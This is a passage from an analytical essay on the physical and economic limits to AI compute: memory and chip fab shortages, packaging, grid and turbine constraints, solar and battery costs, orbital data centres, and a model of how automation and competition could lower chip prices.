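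Forecasts of the memory market in 2030 deserve little confidence. Memory makers benefit when customers believe the shortage will last, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. The chief executive of the PC maker Acer expects PC prices to fall by late 2027, partly because of new supply from China. SK Hynix's shares have lost just over half their value since their mid-year peak. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) attributes the fall to fears that spending on AI will slow because of delays in building data centres and doubts about returns.

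The present shortage is easier to confirm because it shows in memory makers' profits. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter, a margin of 80%. Micron forecast a gross margin of 86.25% for its next quarter. That would mean charging about seven times what its products cost to make, which it could hardly do if customers could easily get memory elsewhere.

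At that margin, $100 of memory costs about $14 to produce. If production cost nothing and Micron kept the same profit per chip, the buyer would save at most $14. If new supply brought the margin down to 50%, the price would fall to about $28, saving the buyer $72. For now, automation would help buyers of memory far more by increasing production than by reducing the cost of production.

A lack of cleanroom space seems to be the main obstacle to making more chips. Chipmakers can install new machines only in these halls, which have filtered air, a steady temperature and supplies of very pure water and gases. Samsung expects its next memory fab at Pyeongtaek to open by 2028, and Micron expects no output from its new plant in Hiroshima before 2028. These and other large fabs will all need lithography machines when they open, so the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines could become the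 tighter limit around 2028.

Logic chips are scarce too, though the evidence of a shortage is less extreme. ASML's customers in both logic and memory expect demand to exceed their own supply until at least 2028.

### Packaging can grow faster

In 2023 and 2024, advanced packaging was probably the tightest limit on AI chips. TSMC places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin slab with very fine wiring, then mounts the slab on a larger base. Industry analysts expected TSMC to expand its capacity for this from about 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to around 120,000 at the end of 2026. If each wafer holds 16 to 20 modules, 120,000 wafers a month is enough for 23 to 29 million modules a year, somewhat more than Deloitte's 20 million AI chips. This small margin shrinks as modules get bigger and fewer fit on a wafer.

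Packaging plants also seem quicker to build. SK Hynix planned to build a $13 billion packaging and testing plant for high-bandwidth memory in about 20 months, starting in April 2026 and finishing by the end of 2027, compared with the four to five years that Chey gives for wafers.

Outside Asia, chip packagers may find it harder to hire skilled people than to find space. According to Deloitte's report, packaging expertise is scarce in the United States and Europe.

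### Why new wafer capacity takes years

Construction accounts for less than half of Chey's four to five years. A 2021 study by John VerWey for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found how long fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took to go from the start of construction to production. The average was about 19 months in Japan, 20 in South Korea, 22 in Taiwan, 23 in China and 24 in the United States. American projects slowed over time, averaging about 30 months in the 2010s. Exyte, a company that builds fabs, has since reported construction times of about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States.

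If American builders could match the speed of Taiwan's, they would finish a fab a year and a half sooner without any new technology. Taiwan has crews who go from one fab to the next, suppliers nearby and officials who know what a fab needs. Digital workers could supply some of this experience, for example by planning the work, checking drawings and coordinating thousands of deliveries, but replacing the welders and pipefitters would require capable robots.

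Existing sites have a similar advantage. Chey says building takes equally long anywhere outside Korea, while Korea already has the infrastructure, according to TweakTown's *Sound the alarm, DRAM shortage and memory crisis could last until 2030* (2026). A company that opens a fab in a new place first has to arrange power, water, roads and suppliers.

The owner needs permits before construction, and how long these take depends largely on politics. SpaceX applied to Grimes County, Texas, in May 2026 to build a huge chip factory, and faced an angry public hearing after a further filing in June, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). The factory would take water from a nearby reservoir and burn natural gas for power. Work still began in August. Where local politicians are less supportive, the same objections could delay a factory for years. As with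 a new mine, digital workers could speed up the paperwork but not the hearings or court cases.

Some work has a minimum duration. The mirrors in an EUV machine must be smooth almost to the width of an atom, and the optics company Zeiss takes many months to make and measure a set. Engineers at a new fab also can't tell how good its chips are until the first wafers are finished, which takes three months. More digital workers can't speed up either process much, though they might find ways to use fewer polishing rounds or test wafers.

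### Learning to make chips that work

A new fab usually starts with a poor yield, the share of its chips that work. A common simple model relates yield to the size of the die and the number of defects:

Y = e^(−A × D)

A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A large logic die for an AI chip covers about 8 square centimetres. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, only 2% of these dies would work. The share rises to 20% at 0.2 defects and to 60%, the yield Epoch AI assumes for the B200, at 0.064. In practice, designers include spare circuits, so a die can still work with some defects.

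Halving the defects again would raise the yield from 60% to 77%. The fab would get 29% more working dies from the same machines, staff and wafers. ASML plans to increase its shipments by about the same percentage in 2027.

But engineers first have to find the cause of each defect. It might be a worn part, a contaminated chemical, or two steps that are each within their limits but don't work well together. They see the damage weeks after it occurs, when many more wafers have already passed through the same machine. After they change something, they have to wait again to see whether it worked.

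Digital workers could help a lot here, because much of the work consists of searching machine records and images for patterns, though someone would still have to open the machines and replace worn parts. Copying an experienced AI engineer to a new site would also be quicker than training hundreds of people. TechInsights cites a rule of thumb that the first fab at a new site with an unskilled workforce costs 150% of the usual amount. It found that TSMC's wafers cost less than 10% more in Arizona, which suggests that most of the extra cost comes from inexperience and is temporary.

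### Money that waits for certainty

Memory makers have the money to expand faster. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. The 2026 figure is less than half of its operating profit in the third quarter alone. Ganglani reports that the company also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, although much of that comes from one-off gains on its stake in another memory company.

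With only three large makers of high-bandwidth memory, each has some reason to expand slowly to keep prices high. But each also risks building too much. Memory prices have crashed many times, and a fab ordered during a shortage may open after it ends. Suppose a $20 billion fab earns $10 billion a year while the shortage lasts and nothing afterwards. The company breaks even if the shortage continues for two years after the fab opens, and loses half its investment if the shortage continues for only one. It has to decide whether to build four years before the fab opens, when it is hard to predict how long the shortage will last.

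At the start of 2026, Deloitte said memory makers were cautious about overbuilding and expected the industry's capital spending on DRAM, the main type of memory, to rise only 14% that year. It also noted that global chip revenue grew 22% in 2025, while silicon wafer shipments rose an estimated 5.4%. Hutcheson notes low growth in chip equipment, though ASML's sales have since picked up strongly and should rise about 36% in 2026.

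A company's caution about demand also limits how much its suppliers prepare to make. In 2025, ASML had Zeiss prepare for far fewer immersion machines (the most advanced DUV type) than customers turned out to want. Dassen says this held back shipments in the first half of 2026. ASML can reach its planned totals for 2027 and 2028 within its existing cleanrooms, so it might have expanded production sooner if it had foreseen the demand.

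Long contracts reduce the risk. SK Hynix has agreements covering more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and ASML already has orders for 2028. Digital workers could improve forecasts a little, but nobody can be sure how much computing AI companies will buy in 2030. Revenue would probably persuade investors. If digital workers earned far more than their computers cost, buyers could pay for new fabs in advance.

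Shorter construction times would help too. In the example above, a fab that opened two years earlier would have two more profitable years, so the owner would need less confidence about the distant future. By removing delays, automation would therefore also make investors somewhat more willing to invest.

### Terafab, so far

Elon Musk's companies are attempting the largest expansion. In March, he announced Terafab, a joint Tesla and SpaceX project that would make logic chips, memory and masks, and package and test the chips, in one building. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project* reports that he wants to make enough chips each year to draw a terawatt of power, about 50 times his estimate of current world output. He gave no timeline then, but the project now has some dates and has moved to Grimes County.

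| | Announced | Done by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Site | 9.3 million square metres, for $55 billion and possibly $119 billion | Buildings going up in a first phase worth $16.8 billion |
| First working chip | A simple memory test chip from a research site in Austin, around May or June 2027 | None |
| Mass production | Third quarter of 2028 | None |
| Output | 100,000 wafers a month, later 1 million | None |
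| Partners | TSMC might rent part of the site | Intel has joined |

*Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026), a Russian report with photographs of the site, gives the dates for chips. OKDiario's *Elon Musk empieza a construir la fábrica de chips más grande* dates the start of work to 6 August. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) cites construction data that list the first phase as starting in October. Either date is about two years before the third quarter of 2028. That pace would be normal in Taiwan but fast for the United States, especially for owners who have never run an advanced fab. Musk denies that TSMC will run the plant for them.

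Getting the machines could be harder than constructing the building. Jacobs (2026), in *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin*, quotes the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon, who says a new customer probably waits a couple of years for one of ASML's machines. ASML's order book for 2027 was already nearly full in July. On the assumptions used earlier, making 100,000 logic wafers a month would require about 18 EUV machines. ASML's third-quarter sales average about $270 million per machine, so 18 would cost nearly $5 billion. Terafab could afford that, but it would have had to order early.

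Making a million logic wafers a month would take about 180 machines, nearly as many as ASML plans to ship in 2027 and 2028 combined. If half the wafers were for memory, it would still take about 110. Terafab can't reach this scale within a few years unless ASML expands much faster or Musk's companies find another way to print chips.

Musk argues that putting everything in one building will let engineers make a chip, test it, correct the mask and try again without shipping wafers between sites. This would help a little. If the wafer takes three months to make and shipping adds a week to each round, cutting out the shipping would shorten the round by about 7%. Rasgon points out that logic, memory and packaging need different processes, which is why the industry usually keeps them in separate plants.

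### Robots and AI already at work

Software has helped to run fabs for decades. It uses measurements of one batch of wafers to adjust a machine's settings for the next, so that small errors don't build up. Newer AI could also choose settings for new manufacturing steps.

In a 2023 study in *Nature*, researchers at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, had engineers and algorithms compete to find settings for etching a narrow hole. They used a simulated machine that charged for each experiment. The best engineer spent about $105,000. The algorithms alone usually did worse, because they wasted experiments on settings an engineer would have known to avoid. When the engineer did the early rounds and an algorithm made the fine adjustments, the cost fell by about half. The algorithms had no physics built into them, so today's AI, which has some knowledge of physics, might manage the early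 rounds too. The study's result still has to be repeated on real wafers.

Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn announced in 2025 that humanoid robots would work at Foxconn's Houston factory, which assembles AI servers. Server assembly is a good test of how well robots adapt, because the cables, heavy trays and cooling pipes vary from one model to the next. The announcement doesn't show whether the robots can do the work as quickly and reliably as people.

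Output has so far risen through less striking changes. ASML raised its yearly EUV shipments from 44 to about 65, and Fouquet says it can reach 110 by making better use of its existing cleanrooms. Its customers are buying so many upgrades for the machines they already own that sales of upgrades and servicing beat the company's third-quarter forecast by about €400 million. Digital workers could plausibly speed up this kind of engineering and planning before anyone has a robot that can assemble an EUV machine.

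## Is energy a limit, and could automated solar production lift it?

Electricity is only about 7% of the yearly cost of a data centre, but the chips and the building earn nothing until the site has power. Scaling up the Carnegie report's estimate for a smaller site, a full one-gigawatt data centre would bring in close to $2 billion a month at mid-2026 rents, while its electricity costs about $590 million a year. An owner who waits one month for power loses as much revenue as the site would spend on electricity in three years. (The loss is smaller if the chips can work somewhere else in the meantime.)

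Such an owner will pay far more than the usual price for electricity that arrives sooner. The amount of energy available therefore matters more to Karnofsky's argument than its price. Automated solar production would help a great deal if it brought new power sooner, but only making power cheaper would help very little.

### The wait for the grid

A grid operator has to meet demand on the hottest afternoon and the coldest evening of the year, with some capacity in reserve. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) estimate in *US Grid Constraints* that the American grid is gaining only about 15 gigawatts a year of capacity that operators can count on at such times. They expect yearly data-centre additions to rise from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 by 2030, and the grid's spare capacity to run out in 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells these forecasts.

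They also describe how utilities promise a site 500 megawatts for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029, often without paying any penalty. The usual reason is slow equipment delivery. Gas turbines and the large transformers that connect power stations to the grid take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. A new gas-fired power station therefore takes at least four years instead of two.

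Other estimates of turbine delivery times are longer. A Wood Mackenzie analyst quoted in CNA's *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines* puts the American average at six years. Worldwide orders exceed 100 gigawatts, while factories can make 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. By July, GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy's lead times were three years or more in August (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). The estimates differ partly because smaller turbines take only 18 to 36 months.

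Automation could shorten these waits, but perhaps not quickly. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* describes a workshop where manufacturers and researchers listed what holds production back. They named shortages of people skilled in precision casting, coatings and repair, and the supply of rare metals such as rhenium and hafnium. Robots could eventually do the casting, but production would still depend on the supply of these metals.

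### Texas stops approving connections

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid, and paused approvals until the audit was complete. Data centres accounted for about 90% of the 474 gigawatts that large users had requested, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The grid's record peak demand is just over 90 gigawatts. ERCOT, which runs the grid, suspended its first group study of large users and stopped letting data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on.

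In September, Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. That pause ended in mid-November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the earlier pause on grid connections had ended. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The grid pause may outlast the audit, because Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the November election, has pledged a moratorium on data centres.

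The 474 gigawatts is far more than companies will build, partly because developers often apply in several places for a data centre they will build once. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it put 204 projects totalling 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302 gigawatts from the study. Even 66 gigawatts is almost three-quarters of the record peak, and cheaper generating equipment would not have kept the approvals going.

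### Can money get round the shortage?

Ostrovsky (2026) thinks the United States will probably manage to supply its data centres, since companies that can afford the chips can also pay to find the power (*What you need to know about AI energy use*). Elon Musk's xAI, for example, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, though pessimistic about the grid, reach a similar conclusion. They expect well over half of new American data centres to generate their own power from 2028, and say that finding alternatives to the big turbine makers proved far easier than many had feared. Small engines and fuel cells are quicker to obtain. AI companies have also come to accept more downtime. Many of Meta's AI data centres aim to run 99% of the time, rather than the traditional 99.999%, and have no backup generators, which saves about $1 million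 per megawatt.

On-site power has become more expensive, but not enough to deter such buyers. The Vanguard USA cites an industry expert who wrote in March that average turbine prices had risen from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. At the higher price, turbines to power a one-gigawatt data centre and its cooling would cost about $3.4 billion, or 9% of the $38 billion the site costs to build.

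Data centres could also make better use of the existing grid. Grids must be large enough to meet a few hours of extreme demand, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. Researchers at Duke University found that nearly 100 gigawatts of new demand would fit if large users cut their consumption by 0.5% over the year, usually for less than three hours at a time, according to Mother Jones (2025). Ostrovsky gives 76 gigawatts for a cut of 0.25%. For comparison, the world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

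On Epoch's cost model, losing 0.25% of a one-gigawatt site's computing would waste only about $21 million a year. Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Spare generating capacity doesn't help a site that has no transformer or whose local power lines are full. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that getting power to where people need it matters more than the choice between gas, nuclear and solar.

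China seems to have avoided the problem. Fortune (2025) reports that Rui Ma, an analyst who toured China's AI centres in 2025, found that people there treated energy as a "solved problem". The American shortage therefore probably comes more from slow approvals and full order books than from a physical scarcity of energy. It delays particular sites by years, but the evidence that it limits the world's supply of computing is weaker than the evidence that memory chips do.

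### What goes into the cost of a solar plant

Solar plants don't need turbines or fuel, and anyone who wants more power can buy mass-market panels and batteries. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025), whose author led the development of the Cray T3E supercomputer, compares this to the 1980s, when anyone who wanted to build a larger computer could buy mass-market processors and memory chips.

The worldwide average cost of solar electricity fell from 41.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 4.3 cents in 2024, according to figures cited in Souto (2026). The table breaks down the cost of an illustrative American solar plant at $1.10 per watt of panels. The amounts are rounded assumptions, and actual costs vary a good deal from site to site.

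| Item | Cents per watt | What automation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 30 | Better cells and cheaper factories would help; tariffs would remain |
| Frames, inverters, cables and transformers | 33 | Cheaper manufacturing would help, but much of the cost is metal |
| Labour on site | 12 | Robots could do most of it |
| Grid connection | 8 | Robots could do some of the building; an off-grid plant avoids it |
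| Land and permits | 4 | Software could prepare the applications |
| Overheads, taxes, contingency and profit | 23 | Software could do some of the office work |
| **Total** | **110** | |

If robots did all the work on site for free, this plant would cost 11% less. Trade policy affects the cost more. Panels have recently sold for around 10 cents per watt in China and nearly three times as much in the United States, mainly because of tariffs and other trade barriers. Buying panels at the Chinese price would save about 20 cents per watt.

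Finance doesn't appear in the table because investors collect their return over the plant's life. Under the capital recovery formula Epoch uses for data centres, a plant that lasts 30 years and must return 7% a year costs 8.1 cents a year for every dollar spent on building it. Without a return, it would cost 3.3 cents, so investors' returns account for nearly 60% of the yearly capital cost. Lowering the return to 4% would cut that cost by 28%, two and a half times the saving from free labour on site. Robots might reduce the return investors ask for by making construction faster and more predictable, but they can't change interest rates.

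### The learning curve

The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. Economists call this pattern a learning curve:

price after n doublings = starting price × (1 − 0.20)^n

Panels that cost 30 cents per watt would cost 24 cents after one doubling, 19 cents after two, and about 15 cents after three. But if nothing else became cheaper, three doublings would take only 15 cents off the $1.10 plant, or 13%.

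Three doublings would also require making seven times as many panels as the world has made so far. The world has made roughly 3 terawatts' worth, so it would need another 21. That would take 32 years at about 0.65 terawatts a year, or a little over three years if automation raised production tenfold.

Prices might not fall ten times as fast, because some of the past decline came from research, which takes time, and only some from larger factories. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik found in 2018 that research was the most important cause between 1980 and 2012, and that larger scale became nearly as important after 2001. A sudden rise in production would bring the gains from scale but not all the research. Digital workers could do more of the research too, but laboratory work would still cause delays.

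More efficient cells would lower the cost of the rest of a solar plant as well as the panels. If panels turned 30% of sunlight into electricity instead of 23%, a plant would need 23% less panel area for the same power, and so fewer frames, less land and less work. Laboratory cells with a layer of perovskite, a cheap crystalline material, on top of silicon have passed 34%. But perovskites tend to break down in heat, moisture and light, and proving that a panel lasts 25 years outdoors takes much longer than designing it. Engineers speed up the tests with heat and strong light, but investors also want to see how panels perform in real weather.

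### Robots in the factory and the field

Solar panel factories already use little hand labour. Machines slice silicon into wafers, turn the wafers into cells, solder the cells together and seal them under glass. The factories, mostly in China, can make more than a terawatt of panels a year, but the world installed only about 0.6 terawatts in 2024. Automating them further would add little to the power supply at present, because many are short of customers.

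Building the plant takes more people. Crews drive steel posts into the ground, attach frames, lift each panel into place and connect the cables. Companies sell driverless machines that put in the posts, and others that lift and position panels. The American power company AES unveiled a panel-installing robot, Maximo, in 2024 and claimed it could do the job in half the time and at half the cost. Mounting panels is only one part of the work. If it accounts for a third of on-site labour costs, halving the cost of mounting would save 2 cents per watt.

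The time saved could be more valuable. Supplying one gigawatt of steady power in a sunny place takes about 6 gigawatts of solar capacity, or around 10 million panels. If each crew mounts one panel every two minutes for ten hours a day, 100 crews need about 11 months. Robots that worked twice as fast would save more than five months, if the posts, cables and batteries were ready in time.

### Power through the night

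A data centre that ran only in daylight would need no batteries, but its chips would be idle more than half the time. Since the hardware and the building make up most of the cost, each operation would cost about twice as much. Storing electricity to keep the chips running would add much less to the cost.

Ember, an energy think tank that favours clean power, calculates in *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025) that supplying one kilowatt of steady power on an average day in Las Vegas takes 5 kilowatts of panels and a 17-kilowatt-hour battery. In the sunniest places, solar with batteries could get 97% of the way to constant supply for $104 per megawatt-hour. A one-gigawatt data centre that bought all its power at that price would pay about $740 million a year for electricity instead of $590 million, which would add less than 2% to its total cost.

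The remaining 3% is harder to supply. Several cloudy days in a row can empty any affordable battery, and doubling the battery for a few days a year is very expensive. Leaving the site idle for 3% of the year would waste about $250 million, so most owners would want gas generators or a grid connection for those days. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) considers hydrogen as an alternative, because batteries are poorly suited to storing solar energy from summer to winter.

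How reliably solar panels and batteries can supply power depends heavily on location. Ember modelled 6 gigawatts of panels with 17 gigawatt-hours of batteries in cities around the world, according to Carbon Brief. Reccessary reports that this system would supply a steady gigawatt for 99% of the hours in a year in Muscat, Oman, but only 62% in Birmingham, England.

Batteries have become much cheaper. Equipment delivered from China costs around $75 per kilowatt-hour, and installation and grid connection add about $50, according to Ember's *Batteries now cheap enough to deliver solar when it is needed*. Ember puts the cost of storing a megawatt-hour at $65, so storing half of each day's output would add $33 to the average solar price of $43, for a total of $76 per megawatt-hour, as Balkan Green Energy News reports. This is less than $104 because the batteries would only move power from day to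 night, not cover long cloudy spells.

*Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, a preprint covering the continental United States, implies a less favourable figure. It finds that connecting panels, batteries and computers by direct current, which removes the need for inverters, saves 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 17%. The average cost after that saving would therefore be about 34 cents, four times the grid price in Epoch's model. At 34 cents, a one-gigawatt site would pay about $1.8 billion a year more for electricity, raising its total cost by a fifth. The average includes many places where nobody would build an off-grid solar plant. Still, $1.8 billion is less than one month's revenue at mid-2026 rents, so even very expensive solar power could be worth buying if it were available much sooner than a grid connection.

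Combining solar with gas looks more practical. Researchers from Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids looked for land in the American Southwest for off-grid solar plants with batteries and gas backup. According to pv magazine's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024), they found enough to supply 1,200 gigawatts, 12 times what Ostrovsky thinks American AI data centres could demand in 2030. They judged that a system with 44% solar was economically viable, and that one with up to 90% might suit customers who wanted lower emissions. Scale Microgrids builds such systems, so it has a commercial interest in the findings.

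SemiAnalysis expects the United States to be adding 84 gigawatts of data centres a year by 2030. If they all ran on solar, each year's additions would need about 420 gigawatts of panels and 1,400 gigawatt-hours of batteries, at Ember's ratio for Las Vegas. The world's idle panel factories could make nearly that many panels in a year. The batteries would be harder to supply, because that is more than the world used for all purposes in 2024. Automating battery factories and the mines that supply them could therefore do more for solar-powered computing than automating panel factories.

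### How fast can solar panels pay back their energy?

Making a solar panel takes energy to purify silicon, melt glass and smelt aluminium. A solar plant's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate as much energy as went into making it. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory estimated in 2024 that this is between 0.5 and 1.2 years for large American plants, depending mainly on sunlight and how the panels are made. The plants last about 30 years, so they generate many times the energy used to make them.

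Payback time also limits how quickly a solar-powered industry could copy itself. Suppose it gets all its energy from solar plants and uses a fraction f of their output to build more of them. If the payback time is T years, the fastest possible growth is:

growth rate = f / T, so doubling time = 0.69 × T / f

With a payback time of one year and all the energy going into new plants, capacity could double every 0.69 years, or about eight months. This assumes that a plant starts generating as soon as the industry has spent the energy to make it. A six-month delay would raise the doubling time to almost a year. Putting all the energy into new plants would also leave no power for computers. If 90% of the electricity went to computers and other uses, the doubling time would be nearly seven years, even without the delay.

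The estimates of energy payback time don't apply exactly to an all-electric industry. They usually credit a panel with the fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, and that fuel can contain almost three times as much energy as the electricity. Panels from a factory that replaced fuel with electric heat might therefore take longer than estimated to generate the energy used to make them, and making batteries also takes energy.

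But solar factories don't have to run on solar power alone. They now use coal, gas, hydroelectric and nuclear power, so the industry can grow faster than its own output would allow until it becomes a large share of the world's energy supply. Energy payback time can also fall. Manufacturers cut the silicon in a panel from about 16 grams per watt in 2004 to about 2 grams two decades later, and AI research on thinner cells could reduce it further. The limit therefore depends on the kind of panel. With present panels, it rules out a solar-powered industry that doubles every month, but not one that doubles every year or two.

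### Data centres in orbit

A solar panel in an orbit that is almost always in sunlight can generate up to eight times as much electricity over a year as it would on the ground, according to Google. It also needs hardly any batteries and no land or grid connection. Karnofsky had these advantages in mind when he added space to his list of inputs.

The main objection is the cost of launch. If the panels, radiators and computers together weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which would be light for a satellite, a one-gigawatt data centre would weigh 10,000 tonnes. At about $1,500 a kilogram, the list price for a full Falcon Heavy rocket, launching it would cost $15 billion, slightly more than the $14 billion that the building, cooling and electrical systems cost on Earth. At $200 a kilogram, launch would cost $2 billion, but the owner would also have to pay for the satellites.

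Cooling is also difficult, because space has no air or water to carry heat away and satellites have to radiate it. At 60°C, a flat radiator gives off about 1.25 kilowatts per square metre of panel, counting both sides, so a gigawatt needs around 0.8 square kilometres of radiator. Radiation in orbit also causes errors and gradually damages electronics, and technicians can't easily replace failed chips there.

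Tests of computing in orbit have been small. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and ran a language model on it. Google exposed its TPUs to a proton beam on the ground and found that they tolerated more radiation than it expected them to receive in five years in orbit. It planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. But Google doesn't expect launch prices to fall to $200 a kilogram until the mid-2030s. The turbines that GE Vernova is now reserving for 2031 should arrive a few years earlier.

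## How much cheaper would computing become if some or all of these were automated?

Free electricity would make computing about 7% cheaper, and free labour inside a chip factory would save less than $20 on a chip that sells for around $35,000. Both savings are small, but automation might deliver many savings at once. They are easy to add up if every computer keeps needing the same amount of each input, an assumption economists call a fixed recipe.

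### Adding up the savings

Suppose each input has a cost share s and becomes k times cheaper. With a fixed recipe, the price of computing changes as follows:

new price / old price = s₁/k₁ + s₂/k₂ + s₃/k₃ + …

An input whose price stays the same has k = 1, so its whole share remains in the sum. If electricity became free, its term would disappear and the other terms would add up to 0.93.

Suppose that everything except electricity became ten times cheaper. The new price of computing would be 0.93/10 + 0.07 = 0.163 of the old one, making computing about six times cheaper. Even if everything else became free, the price would still be 7% of the old one, so computing could become at most about 14 times cheaper. If an input with a 20% share stayed at its old price, computing could become at most five times cheaper.

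Better chips can push the price of an operation below the floor. If research doubles the work a chip does at the same cost and power use, the right-hand side of the formula must be divided by two.

### When one input can replace another

The mix of inputs used to produce computing rarely stays fixed for long. For example, if chips became almost free while electricity stayed expensive, a data centre owner could buy more chips and run each one more slowly at a lower voltage, which uses less electricity per operation.

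The elasticity of substitution, σ, is a number for how easily one input replaces another. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to electricity and buyers respond by using 0.5% more chips per unit of electricity, σ is 0.5. A fixed recipe has a σ of zero. For two inputs, the standard formula is:

new price / old price = (s₁ × k₁^(σ−1) + s₂ × k₂^(σ−1))^(1/(1−σ))

If automation makes 90% of a product's inputs 100 times cheaper and leaves the other 10% unchanged, the product becomes about 28 times cheaper when σ = 0.5. The first term is 0.9 × 100^(−0.5) = 0.09 and the second is 0.1. Squaring their sum, 0.19, gives a new price of 0.036 times the original.

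| Elasticity of substitution | How many times cheaper the product becomes | The most it could fall if the 90% became free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed recipe) | 9 | 10 times cheaper |
| 0.5 | 28 | 100 times cheaper |
| 1 | 63 | No limit |

(The formula doesn't work at an elasticity of exactly 1, so economists use its limit, which here is 100^(−0.9).) A modest ability to substitute therefore lowers the floor from 10% of the old price to 1%, and at an elasticity of 1 or more there is no floor.

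The elasticity also depends on how long people have to adapt. A chip packager that runs out of T-glass can't redesign its packages in a month, but it might in five years. Factories could change even more. Binder argues that production requires dexterity today because people designed every process around workers with hands. A robot doesn't need to grip a drill and pull the trigger if the drill is part of its arm. Estimates that assume robots will replace workers in existing factories without other changes therefore probably understate the long-run savings from automation.

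### The profit on each chip

Nvidia's profit on its chips is 36% of the yearly cost of Epoch's data centre, a larger share than any physical input. Automation can lower production costs, but this profit is charged on top of them, so what happens to it depends on competition.

A B200 costs Nvidia about $6,400 to make and sells for $35,000. If production became free and Nvidia kept the same gross profit per chip, the price would fall 18%, to $28,600. If production costs stayed the same but Nvidia charged only 20% more than them, the price would fall 78%, to $7,680, without any automation.

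Nvidia couldn't stay in business at $7,680, though, because a markup of $1,280 wouldn't cover the roughly $3,000 per chip that it spends on R&D, sales and administration. A 20% markup on all its costs, including these, gives a price of about $11,300, still 68% below today's. This seems a better guess at what strong competition could achieve.

The suppliers make large profits too. The table shows operating profit as a percentage of revenue, calculated from figures in Nvidia's results, Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) and RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook; Warns About Supply Constraints* (2026). Nvidia's quarter ends about a month after the others.

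| Company | Main product for AI chips | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Finished AI chips | 63% | 67% |
| SK Hynix | Memory | 47% | 80% |
| TSMC | Logic dies and packaging | 51% | 59% |
| ASML | Lithography machines | 33% | 44% |

If the memory makers and TSMC earned their 2025 margins on the parts of a B200, about $2,800 of its $6,400 production cost was their profit. This figure is rough because the margins cover everything these companies sell. Some of the profit is the ordinary return that investors in very expensive factories would demand even in a competitive market.

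### Why shortages keep prices up

A shortage can greatly increase a chipmaker's profits. According to figures in Korea JoongAng Daily, SK Hynix's quarterly revenue rose by about 80 trillion won in a year, and its operating profit rose by about 72 trillion. Nine-tenths of the extra revenue was profit, so higher costs can't explain most of the increase.

When supply is short, lower production costs may not reduce the price at all. Suppose buyers would take 20 million AI chips a year at $35,000 each, or 40 million at $20,000, but suppliers can make only 20 million. If production became free, suppliers could still sell all 20 million at $35,000, so they would have no reason to charge less. If they could make 40 million, they would have to drop the price to $20,000 to sell them all, even if each chip still cost the same to make. The estimate of an 18% saving from free production is therefore optimistic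 while the shortage lasts.

Buyers may soon pay more. Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs on orders it had already accepted, but it plans new prices for its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. It expects the new prices to help bring its gross margin back up to 72–73%.

Rival chips haven't stopped Nvidia from charging high prices so far. Around the time of the B200's launch, SemiAnalysis put the gross margin on the previous generation's H100 at more than 85%, even though the big cloud companies were already increasing production of their own chips. On Nvidia's results call in November 2026, an analyst asked whether the company would accept lower margins to defend its market share against such chips. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, largely avoided the question.

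Suppose AI made it easy for ten more companies to design a chip as good as Nvidia's. They would all need high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix says its memory is effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. If the supply of memory didn't grow, the new companies would bid up its price. Much of Nvidia's profit would then move to the memory makers, and people buying AI chips would save little.

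Once memory and packaging were plentiful, the same ten companies would have to compete for customers, and the price of a chip could fall towards the cost of making it. New memory makers would help sooner than new chip designers, but they would first have to build factories and learn to run them. Cheap design and plentiful production would therefore lower prices much more together than either would alone.

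### Labour at every stage

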